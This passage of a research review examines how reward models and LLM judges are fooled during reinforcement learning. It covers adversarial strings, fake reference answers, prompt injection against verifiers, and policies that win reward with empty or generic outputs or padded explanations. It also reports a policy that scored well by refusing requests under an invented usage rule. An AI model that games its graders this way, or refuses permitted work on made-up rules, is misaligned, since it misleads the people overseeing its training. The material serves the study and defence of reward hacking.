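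Master-RM held up well against strings discovered on other models, which fooled it on 2% to 10% of prompts, depending on the dataset. But the ten older phrases had fooled it on at most 0.02% of prompts, so testing with those phrases alone overstated its robustness.

Li and colleagues then used the pool to fine-tune three judges as a defense. The training set had 10,000 examples, half of which the judge should accept. The half it should reject consisted of discovered strings, plausible sentences containing such strings, and ordinary wrong answers. Each judge trained only on strings discovered on models from its own family, such as Llama or Qwen. The table shows the share of prompts on which the judge wrongly accepted at least one string. The last column uses 3,954 new strings from a second search, run on two undefended models with a different random seed.

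| Judge and training | Strings from its own family | Strings from other families | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, no defense | 99.1% | 30.4% | not reported |
| Omni-Judge, strings sampled at random | 0.0% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, equal sampling from nine kinds | 0.2% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Omni-Judge, the ten older phrases | 0.5% | 15.0% | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B, no defense | 99.4% | 98.3% | not reported |
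| Qwen3-30B, strings sampled at random | 3.7% | 0.4% | 10.3% |

Random sampling overfitted badly on Omni-Judge. It eliminated false acceptances for the family used in training but slightly increased them for the others. On a dataset of questions from many subjects, the false acceptance rate rose from 34% to 72%, almost entirely because of strings that imitate the heading of the reference answer. Only two of the 265 strings in the training pool were of this kind. Equal sampling raised their share to one ninth, and the rate on that dataset fell to 17%. On Qwen3-30B, however, random sampling protected well against other families.

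The comparison with the ten older phrases has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues call training on those phrases the Master-RM recipe, but Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on truncated answers and used the phrases only for testing. The 5-point advantage of the large pool also comes from a single training run per method, and results varied widely with the choice of strings. Ten strings chosen to cover all nine kinds gave 4.0% on other families, 50 chosen in a similar way gave 99.9%, and the ten that had fooled the judge on the most prompts gave 98.2%. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of this variation is chance. But the poor result for the ten most effective strings fits the Adv-RM finding that a narrow set of exploits can do harm.

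A comparison with the published Master-RM is fairer. Strings from other families fooled Master-RM on 1.0% of prompts, compared with 0.5% for the judge Qwen2.5-RLVR after training on the large pool. With 1,200 prompts, that is a difference of about six prompts, and Qwen2.5-RLVR was fooled on only 1.5% before that training.

### Attacking the hardened judges again

Li and colleagues also repeated their search on the hardened judges. In the main text, they report no successes in 50 attempts against Omni-Judge and none in 807 against Qwen3-30B. In an appendix, they report 18 successes in 685 attempts against the third judge, Qwen2.5-RLVR.

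They set aside 15 of those 18 because the strings contained a fake reference answer, which they treat as a separate type of attack that developers should block by cleaning the input. One of the remaining three was a correct answer in different notation, which left two real errors. But strings with the same fake heading are one of the nine kinds in their training data, and better resistance to them accounts for more than half of equal sampling's advantage on Omni-Judge. An evaluation that credits the defense for blocking such strings should also count the ones that get through.

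Like the original attack, the repeated one collected strings that the judge would be likely to write, then checked whether any of them worked. It used the judge's verdicts only to filter these strings, not to guide the search toward better ones, so it is a weaker test than an attack guided by scores.

The test provides almost no evidence about the defense for Omni-Judge. When Li and colleagues had run the same search directly on the undefended judge, they found 526 strings that produced a "yes", but 491 of them contained a correct answer, and each of the other 35 worked on only one prompt. The strings that fooled Omni-Judge on 99% of prompts had come from other models. The repeated search was therefore weak against this judge even before the defense, and 50 failures are compatible with a true success rate of several percent.

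For Qwen3-30B, the second run with a new random seed shows that the repeated attack missed exploits. Strings from the second run fooled the hardened judge on 10.3% of prompts, up from 0.4% for the earlier strings from other families. Part of this increase must come from the larger pool of 3,954 strings, compared with 421 before. The 10.3% is also compatible with zero successes in 807 attempts. If only one string works on each vulnerable prompt, a random pairing of string and prompt succeeds about once in 39,000 tries, so 807 tries would almost certainly all fail.

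Even so, 10.3% is far below the 98.3% that the undefended judge scored on a much smaller pool. The defense gave Qwen3-30B real protection against new strings from the same search. How well it would protect against a search guided by the defended model's scores is unknown.

### Ten training runs

The best evidence for this defense comes from policy training. Li and colleagues trained a small policy (0.5 billion parameters) on 500 competition mathematics problems, ten times with the original Qwen3-30B judge and ten times with the hardened one. For each run, they counted how many of the 8,000 responses the judge wrongly accepted. They repeated the experiment on grade-school problems and called a run collapsed if it had at least 200 false acceptances.

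| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems: mean false acceptances | 655 | 42 |
| Competition problems: median | 168 | 40 |
| Competition problems: collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Grade-school problems: mean false acceptances | 665 | 27 |
| Grade-school problems: median | 86 | 17 |
| Grade-school problems: collapsed runs | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A few very bad runs inflate the original judge's means, so the medians describe a typical run better, and they still fell by 76% and 80%. The share of truly correct answers rose from 15.4% to 19.0% on the competition problems and from 6.2% to 12.8% on the grade-school ones, so the hardened judge was not just rejecting more answers.

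Empty responses made up 88% of the original judge's false acceptances. The hardened judge reduced false acceptances from 11,594 to 74 over the 20 runs. Li and colleagues describe this reduction as protection beyond the discovered pool, but empty responses exploit the same weakness as many of the training strings, which is that the judge accepts responses with no final answer. The runs used random sampling, so they don't test whether equal sampling helps.

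In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the original judge wrongly accepted 96, 164 and 191 responses. None of these runs meets the definition of collapse, and no matching runs used the hardened judge, so the benefit of hardening for stronger policies is unmeasured.

Two further experiments show that attacks with fixed strings can be poor predictors of what happens in training. The judge general-verifier had looked the safest, with false acceptances on less than 4% of prompts in every dataset. When used as the reward, it collapsed in all five runs and falsely accepted about half of all responses. If the policy's solution ended without an answer, the judge made up an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it. Omni-Judge, which the discovered strings had fooled on nearly every prompt, did not collapse even without a defense, because the small policy never found those strings.

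### How much an unrestricted attacker matters

A common reply to adaptive attacks is that an unrestricted attacker is stronger than any policy held near its starting point, and Omni-Judge's result supports this. The gibberish attack is an extreme case. Its search had no KL penalty and passed the attacker's text through a scrambled vocabulary, so a policy that writes ordinary language would almost never produce the resulting text. In the Adv-RM experiments, the dedicated attacker was also stronger, producing successful exploits in 79% to 100% of cases, compared with 18% to 24% for a policy trained for three times the useful number of steps. Most large searches still succeeded against the hardened reward models of Tamber and colleagues, but the policies trained on those models were slightly better.

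But keeping a policy near its starting point is not always enough. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a KL penalty lowered sycophancy from 67.6% to 53.8%, still far above the initial 34.1%, and reduced helpfulness by 9 points. A policy can exploit a reward model without producing unusual text, for example by agreeing with the user or leaving a response empty. General-verifier's collapse also shows that a policy can find an exploit that is missing from a large pool of attack strings.

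An attack meant to predict policy training should therefore be restricted in similar ways to the policy. The Hacker comes close, since it starts from the same model as the policy and is trained with a KL penalty. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, retraining on its exploits reduced exploitation more than Adv-RM did for all three kinds of exploit and all three language models, but it left the policies slightly less helpful in the sycophancy experiments. The KL penalty may not explain the larger reduction, because the Hacker also had to evade a detector.

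## Policy training against reward models that do well on static tests

The direct way to check a reward model is to train a policy on it while tracking a reference reward, because neither fixed tests nor attacks reliably predict what a policy will do in training. Several research groups have done this with reward models that did well on at least some static tests.

### Process reward models under three levels of pressure

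*Reward Under Attack* describes three increasingly demanding tests for process reward models. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The Qwen model's score for a whole solution is the lowest score given to any step, and the Skywork models' score is the last step's score.

The first test uses PRM-BiasBench, a static suite made by having GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. ProcessBench is an existing collection of solutions in which people marked the errors. Four alterations leave the reasoning intact, so the score should stay the same. The other four damage the reasoning or its link to the question, so the score should fall sharply. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

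| Alteration | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changes the average score by at most 0.04, so both models would pass a test of stability under rewording. They respond much less consistently to damaged reasoning. Skywork's score falls by only 0.15 when a solution contains an unfounded assumption.

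The main text and the appendix conflict on unrelated questions. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with a typical drop of about 0.8, while Qwen mostly keeps its score high. But the appendix averages shown above give Qwen the larger drop. The appendix gives Skywork a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The two accounts therefore can't both be right, and the earlier statement that Qwen misses mismatched questions is uncertain.

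In the second test, the researchers used the reward model's gradients to search for tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimized the tokens on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school competition, and then tried them on eight solutions from AIME 2025. With 100 tokens, the smaller Skywork model's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954 on the first set and from 0.305 to 0.924 on the second. The larger Skywork model's score started at 0.287 on the first set and never rose above 0.352. Qwen's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. The researchers conclude that Qwen resists this kind of optimization entirely, but a final score below the starting one may also mean that the search was weak.

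The third test, policy training, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME 2024 problems. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. With Qwen as the reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high. With the smaller Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

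The first two tests could not have found Qwen's exploit because, unlike the policy, neither could leave out the mathematics. Every alteration in the suite starts from a complete solution. The token search only adds text to a flawed solution, whose mistakes can still keep the lowest step score low.

### Measuring how much of the gain is style

For Skywork, the researchers also asked whether the policy's higher scores came from its wording. They rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again. The starting policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246, the trained policy's had 0.641, and the rephrased versions had 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

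(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%.

The researchers attribute this share to style. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, because a false step is still false after rewording and may still score well. The test also lacks a control, because the researchers report no scores for rephrased solutions from the starting policy. If rephrasing alone lowers any solution's score by 0.02, as it did for the larger Skywork model on the suite, the share due to style falls to 38%.

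The suite results come from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, but the training results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which was also far more vulnerable to the token search. Comparing that 0.02 with the drop of 0.169 after training therefore doesn't show that the policy found a sensitivity to style that the suite had missed. Qwen is the only case in which all three tests used the same model.

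The choice of AIME problems is another limitation. A policy this small solves almost none of them, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and it produced few correct solutions for any reward model to reinforce. Accuracy might have stayed near zero even with a perfect reward. Qwen's result is still clear because the policy's output contains no solution.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, in a case where accuracy had room to fall. Before training, 30.5% of the policy's answers were correct, and the verifier accepted 69.5%. After GRPO training, only 2.2% were correct, but the verifier accepted 99.4%. All five runs showed the same pattern. The policy could find the exploit easily because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training.

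### What training on PRM-BiasBench would fix

Nobody had trained the Qwen or Skywork models on PRM-BiasBench, so their failures are evidence that the suite predicts poorly, not that the models overfit to it. The researchers recommend adversarial training against the suite's alterations. This could teach Skywork to penalize unfounded assumptions and both models to check that a solution fits its question. It would do little for stability under rewording, which is already high.

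It also probably wouldn't remove the exploit that Qwen's policy found, because the suite contains no responses that omit the solution. Training on mismatched questions might help indirectly if Qwen learned to check whether a response addresses the question. But a generic opening sentence suits any mathematics problem, so Qwen could learn to spot mismatches and still give that sentence full marks. Adding a few examples of responses without solutions would be a more direct remedy, and researchers would then need to test the defense on other ways of avoiding the mathematics, such as restating the problem.

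The researchers also recommend doing trial runs of policy training before deployment and using rewards that check the final answer as well as the steps. A final-answer check would give the empty sentence no credit.

### A more accurate verifier and a worse policy

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published case of a static improvement followed by a worse training run. It studies verifiers that compare a policy's final answer with a reference answer. Fixed rules check each answer first. They almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some correct ones in unfamiliar notation, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. A language model then rechecks the rejected answers. The policy earns the reward if either check accepts its answer, so the rules can't block an exploit that the language model accepts.

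For the second opinion, Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, then fine-tuned a copy on about 20,000 of the model's own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that the rules had not accepted, average precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Recall (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. On DeepScaleR, the dataset they used for the main policy training, precision went from 0.70 to 0.69, so only recall improved there. A verifier can improve recall by accepting more answers, which doesn't make it harder to fool.

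They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, they sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and used GPT-4o's grades as the reference. GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on this task, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 on 1,000 examples.

With the untuned verifier, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. With the tuned verifier, it jumped well above them after about 450 iterations. Later, GPT-4o's grades fell steeply and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks collapsed. The policy was writing either a single character, such as an opening brace, or long gibberish. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the untuned verifier and 55.0% with the rules alone.

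The tuned verifier also failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics dataset, the reward diverged at about step 400, and the best policy scored 55.5%, below the 58.7% achieved with rules alone. On a general science dataset, the reward diverged after about 200 steps. The resulting policy scored 35.9% on a science benchmark, compared with 41.4% for rules alone and 36.4% before training.

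Huang and colleagues then tested both verifiers on fixed sets of fake answers to 471 problems. The table shows how often each verifier accepted six of the 13 kinds of fake answer.

| Fake answer | Untuned verifier | Tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading opening phrases | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Answer explanations | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| HTML or Markdown | 13.6% | 15.5% |
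| Prompt injection | 5.3% | 16.1% |

Fine-tuning the verifier halved the success rate of gibberish, so a developer who tested only on gibberish would have seen an improvement. Yet gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy later used. Conversely, the untuned verifier accepted almost a quarter of the empty symbols, but the policy trained on it never learned to write them.

Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the untuned verifier. But the same starting policy did exploit the tuned one, which was only slightly more likely to accept an empty symbol. Chance may also explain part of the difference. In Li and colleagues' experiments, five of ten runs with the same undefended judge collapsed. Huang and colleagues report only one run with the untuned verifier, on DeepScaleR, and one run per dataset with the tuned verifier. If every run had the same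 probability of collapse, the chance of seeing three collapses with the tuned verifier and none with the untuned one could be as high as 11%.

This is also not quite suite overfitting, because the fine-tuning aimed at accuracy on ordinary answers and included no exploits, so the tuned verifier doesn't count as defended. But it does show that a verifier can do better on a static test and still lead to a worse training run.

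Higher static accuracy doesn't always have this effect. xVerify-3B-Ia, a verifier that gives its verdict without written reasoning, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78. It accepted at most 1.1% of any kind of fake answer in the table. During policy training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an exploit more text to influence. But xVerify-3B-Ia is also twice as large as the tuned verifier and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

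The same verifier can also give different results in different training setups. The judge general-verifier collapsed in all five runs by Li and colleagues, but when Huang and colleagues combined it with the rules, it produced the best policy on Skywork-OR1, with a score of 60.6%. Li and colleagues used a much smaller policy, which had fewer correct answers to learn from and so perhaps more to gain from an exploit.

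### Exploitation of rubric rewards

Medical questions often have no single correct answer to check against, so developers can write a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". A verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science prompts with two verifiers. Their reference was a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel graded the same answers by the same rubrics, so any difference in reward came from the grading.

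Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited, meaning that it marked them as met now but not at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

| Training verifier | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
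|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In this case, the static test ranked the two verifiers correctly but gave a poor idea of how much they differed. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria before training, but by the end of training the panel rejected 65% of its new credits.

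The exploitation rate can rise even if the number of wrong credits doesn't. Suppose the verifier gives 100 new credits of equal weight at an early checkpoint, and 39 of them are wrong. By a later checkpoint, the policy has learned the easy criteria, so the verifier gives only 60 new credits, and again 39 are wrong. The rate has risen from 39% to 65%. Researchers should therefore report the counts with the rate.

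The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to the original 7-billion-parameter policy. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

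Of 53,447 credits that the verifiers gave wrongly, 36% were for answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% were for something the answer had left unstated, and 29% were for a related idea or topic in place of the specific one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This is encouraging for static tests of rubric verifiers, because a suite built from answers at the start of training would have contained the main kinds of error that the policy exploited later.

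### Which errors a policy exploits

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a narrow task in which they could compute the true reward exactly. In this task, access rules decide whether to allow or block a software agent's action. Each decision depends on some of ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the sensitivity of the request. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features justify each decision.

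A language model with 4 billion parameters explains a decision by citing features. With P as the share of cited features that matter and R as the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers, the true reward is

2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features justify a decision, and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. P is 3/8 and R is 1, so the true reward is 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give this explanation 1, the same as for a perfect one.

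Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each flawed verifier on prepared explanations, some precise, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant features. They measured the selection error, the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. They then trained the policy on each verifier for 150 steps. The policy's true reward before training was 0.731. Where the table shows two values, they come from two runs.

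| Verifier | Selection error before training | Verifier's own score after training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the features are sufficient | 0.208 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant features (recall only) | 0.132 | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
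| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers are optimistic, meaning they overrate explanations on average. Policies exploited both by citing more features. The average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The researchers had predicted this padding before the first of these runs.

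The decision-only verifier failed for another reason. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so all responses in a group received the same score and the policy had nothing to learn from. This happened in 137 of the 150 steps. The true reward drifted slightly downward while the verifier's score stayed at its maximum.

The noisy verifier lowered the true reward about as much as the sufficiency verifier did, but its own scores were also low, which would have alerted a developer. The sufficiency verifier gave near-perfect scores to explanations that had become worse.

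Confusing related features did little harm because it rarely changed which explanation ranked higher. Shang and colleagues make the related theoretical argument that ranking accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, even though different errors affect training differently.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarize their results with the formula

damage ≈ β · s · u,

where damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier. Here s is the selection error on the training task, and u is the share of steps in which the responses in a group received different scores. β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s at 0.1 and u at 0.5, the expected damage would be 0.09 for an optimistic verifier and 0.04 for a pessimistic one.

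They fitted this formula after the original runs, and its numbers did not replicate. In ten further runs with other software and models, the sufficiency verifier always caused some damage, but only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. In three of the ten, the damage was within two standard errors of zero. Optimistic errors were again more harmful than pessimistic errors of the same size. The test before training can therefore suggest which verifiers are dangerous, but not how much harm they will do.

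This static test worked because it included the exploit the policies later found, which was padding explanations, and because the researchers knew the true reward of every example. PRM-BiasBench had no equivalent of the empty opening sentence. For open-ended writing, nobody can list all the exploits a policy might find, so a low selection error would be less reassuring.

### When the reference reward is also wrong

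These experiments are only as reliable as their reference rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical policy with the one trained on GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger verifier. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

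The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. HealthBench has a milder form of this imbalance, with 76% of its weight on inclusion, so its favorable result for this policy isn't fully independent evidence. The stronger verifier mostly prevented errors in applying the rubric but couldn't correct the rubric itself.

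In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a policy that fooled the reference model itself, gpt-oss-120b. They trained small judges to imitate this larger model. Some judges reasoned before giving a score and others scored immediately. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between the two kinds in agreement with gpt-oss-120b, but they led to very different policies. Policies trained on judges without reasoning showed ordinary overoptimization, while those trained on reasoning judges earned high scores from both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

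The outputs showed that the policy earned high rewards by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage rule that prohibited it, and adding an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. The same strategy also worked on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, where an 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Tracking both rewards would have suggested that training was going well, but anyone who read a sample of the outputs would have seen the problem immediately.

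### Why hardened reward models did better

Policy training went better in the earlier experiments with hardened reward models. Tamber and colleagues obtained slightly better policies, Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM to keep policies improving for longer, and Li and colleagues' hardened judge prevented every collapse.

One difference is that all three groups trained their reward models on exploits or adversarial edits, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had no such training and the fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues targeted ordinary accuracy. The rubric study compared two different verifiers, and the exact-oracle study deliberately built flawed ones. None of these experiments shows that hardening a reward model on a suite of exploits made policy training worse.

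The amount of optimization differs even more. Each run by Li and colleagues sampled 8,000 responses. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 in every iteration (8 for each of 1,024 prompts), so their policy had generated about 3.7 million responses before the reward diverged. If an exploit appears in one in a million responses and the policy doesn't change, we would expect to see it 0.008 times in the shorter run and about four times in the longer one. The hardened judge may therefore still have exploits that are too rare to appear in 8,000 responses. A short run can still be enough when exploits are common from the start, as in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where each run sampled only 320 responses.

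KL penalties also varied. Huang and colleagues used none, while Tamber and colleagues set β to 0.01 or 0.02. Mahmoud and colleagues also used 0.01 and still saw extensive exploitation of GPT-4o-mini. These values aren't directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also affects how vulnerable training is to reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three algorithms on models that handle both images and text. GRPO was the most consistently resistant to exploitation, and RLOO, a related method, was vulnerable at every model size. DAPO was about as vulnerable as RLOO with 2-billion-parameter models but about as resistant as GRPO with 8-billion-parameter ones. Li and colleagues used GRPO, while Bukharin and colleagues used RLOO to test Adv-RM. If the pattern also holds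 for text-only models, the Adv-RM test was harder in this respect.

The reference rewards also differ in how easily a policy can fool them. Li and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, while Tamber and colleagues used a language-model judge for open-ended prompts. The advantage Tamber and colleagues found was small enough that it could partly reflect the judge's preferences, and their experiment had no collapse for the defense to prevent. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence because some of their runs with the undefended judge did collapse, and they measured the benefit in correct answers.

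## Replacing and renewing benchmarks

Training a policy on every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers often choose reward models by their benchmark scores. Once the best models approach a perfect score, the benchmark's maintainers have to replace or renew it. RewardBench is the best-documented case, although it measures ordinary ranking accuracy rather than resistance to exploits.

### How RewardBench filled up

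*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs. Most items came from existing evaluations, such as AlpacaEval for chat, LLMBar for trick questions and HumanEvalPack for code. The best reward model at the time, ArmoRM, scored 89.0%, or 90.8% without the older test sets that later rankings left out.

By 2025, the top models scored above 95% on RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) argues that the strongest models now have little room to improve without overfitting to the benchmark. The paper also points out that GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some of the trick questions, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's output.

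### Overlap with training data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained two reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs, and the larger one reached first place on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. The maintainers' script, which looks for runs of 7 to 13 words that occur in both places, gave these counts:

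| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

Preference 700K and Nectar are used to train many other models on the leaderboard, so the problem was not limited to Skywork. Cleaning removed 92% of the Skywork training prompts that matched RewardBench, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the data.

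Scores rose slightly after retraining on the cleaned data, from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger model and from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller one. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. Removing the remaining matches as well made almost no difference. Given the number of items, a RewardBench score has a standard error of about half a point, so the increases could be noise, and the safest conclusion is that cleaning did not hurt performance.

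Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences, but they didn't test this. Also, the script compared only prompts. To learn a test item, a reward model needs some indication of which of the two answers is better, and a shared prompt with different answers may not give one.

Training data that contain complete test items can inflate scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model on a mixture that included three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a model trained on a similar amount of clean data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that overlap with one large training corpus raised scores on some benchmarks but not on others. Finding matching prompts is therefore a good reason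 to retrain without them, but counting them doesn't measure how much they inflated the score.

Further data selection brought the two Skywork models' scores to 96.8% and 95.5%. Liu and colleagues didn't release these versions, partly because they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward.

### How much of the fall was overfitting?

*RewardBench 2* appeared in 2025 and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them, instead of the 50% it would score with two answers. The new benchmark also covers factual errors, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and questions with several equally good answers.

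Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new version than on the original. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on both versions for a range of models, including general-purpose language models used as judges.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 18.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 75.3% | 19.0 |
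| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 66.5% | 23.9 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0% | 64.8% | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 64.9% | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 84.2% | 64.7% | 19.5 |

The additional wrong answers alone could explain up to half of the fall. If the three comparisons were independent, a reward model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 94.3% of the time would rank it above all three 0.943³ = 83.9% of the time. That is a fall of 10.4 points with no change in difficulty. The true effect is probably smaller, because a right answer with an unusually low score tends to rank below several wrong answers at once.

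Harder items probably account for most of the rest of the drop in scores. Developers had presumably not tuned GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for RewardBench, yet the scores of both fell about as much as those of the specialized models.

This comparison doesn't rule out some overfitting. In the table, OffsetBias, GPT-4o and Claude scored almost the same on RewardBench 2 (64.7% to 64.9%), but on the original, OffsetBias led GPT-4o by 2.3 points and Claude by 4.8. Overfitting could explain that lead, but so could a real advantage on the kinds of question in the original. *RewardBench 2* also reports that scores on the two versions were less correlated for other developers' models than for its own, and suggests that overfitting to the first version may be the reason. However, its own models included some trained on deliberately reversed preferences, and such a wide range of quality raises a correlation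 by itself.

RewardBench 2 changed the prompts, the categories and the number of answers all at once, so its scores can't be used to separate these explanations. A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Scoring the new prompts with one randomly chosen wrong answer would isolate the effect of the number of answers. To detect overfitting, researchers could write new pairs from RewardBench's original sources by its original method, then test reward models trained before and after RewardBench appeared. If the older models score 2 points lower on the new pairs than on the original ones, and the newer models score 6 points lower, the new pairs are about 2 points harder and overfitting explains the other 4. Lambert describes a similar practice for language models, in which researchers slightly alter a mathematics benchmark's questions to see which models had fitted the originals.

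### Benchmark scores and trained policies

A harder benchmark is useful only if its scores help developers choose a reward model. RewardBench 2 tested this by using 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and by training policies with 17 reward models. Every policy started from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1% on nine tasks. The two result columns below cover different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

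| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | After policy training | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight matched to the policy | 55.5–68.5% | 59.5–60.7% | 51.2–53.8% |
| A ninth matched model | 49.8% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–41.4% | 38.0–56.4% | 20.8–49.8% |
| Three built on a different language model | 69.5–72.6% | 54.5–56.4% | 54.7–56.4% |
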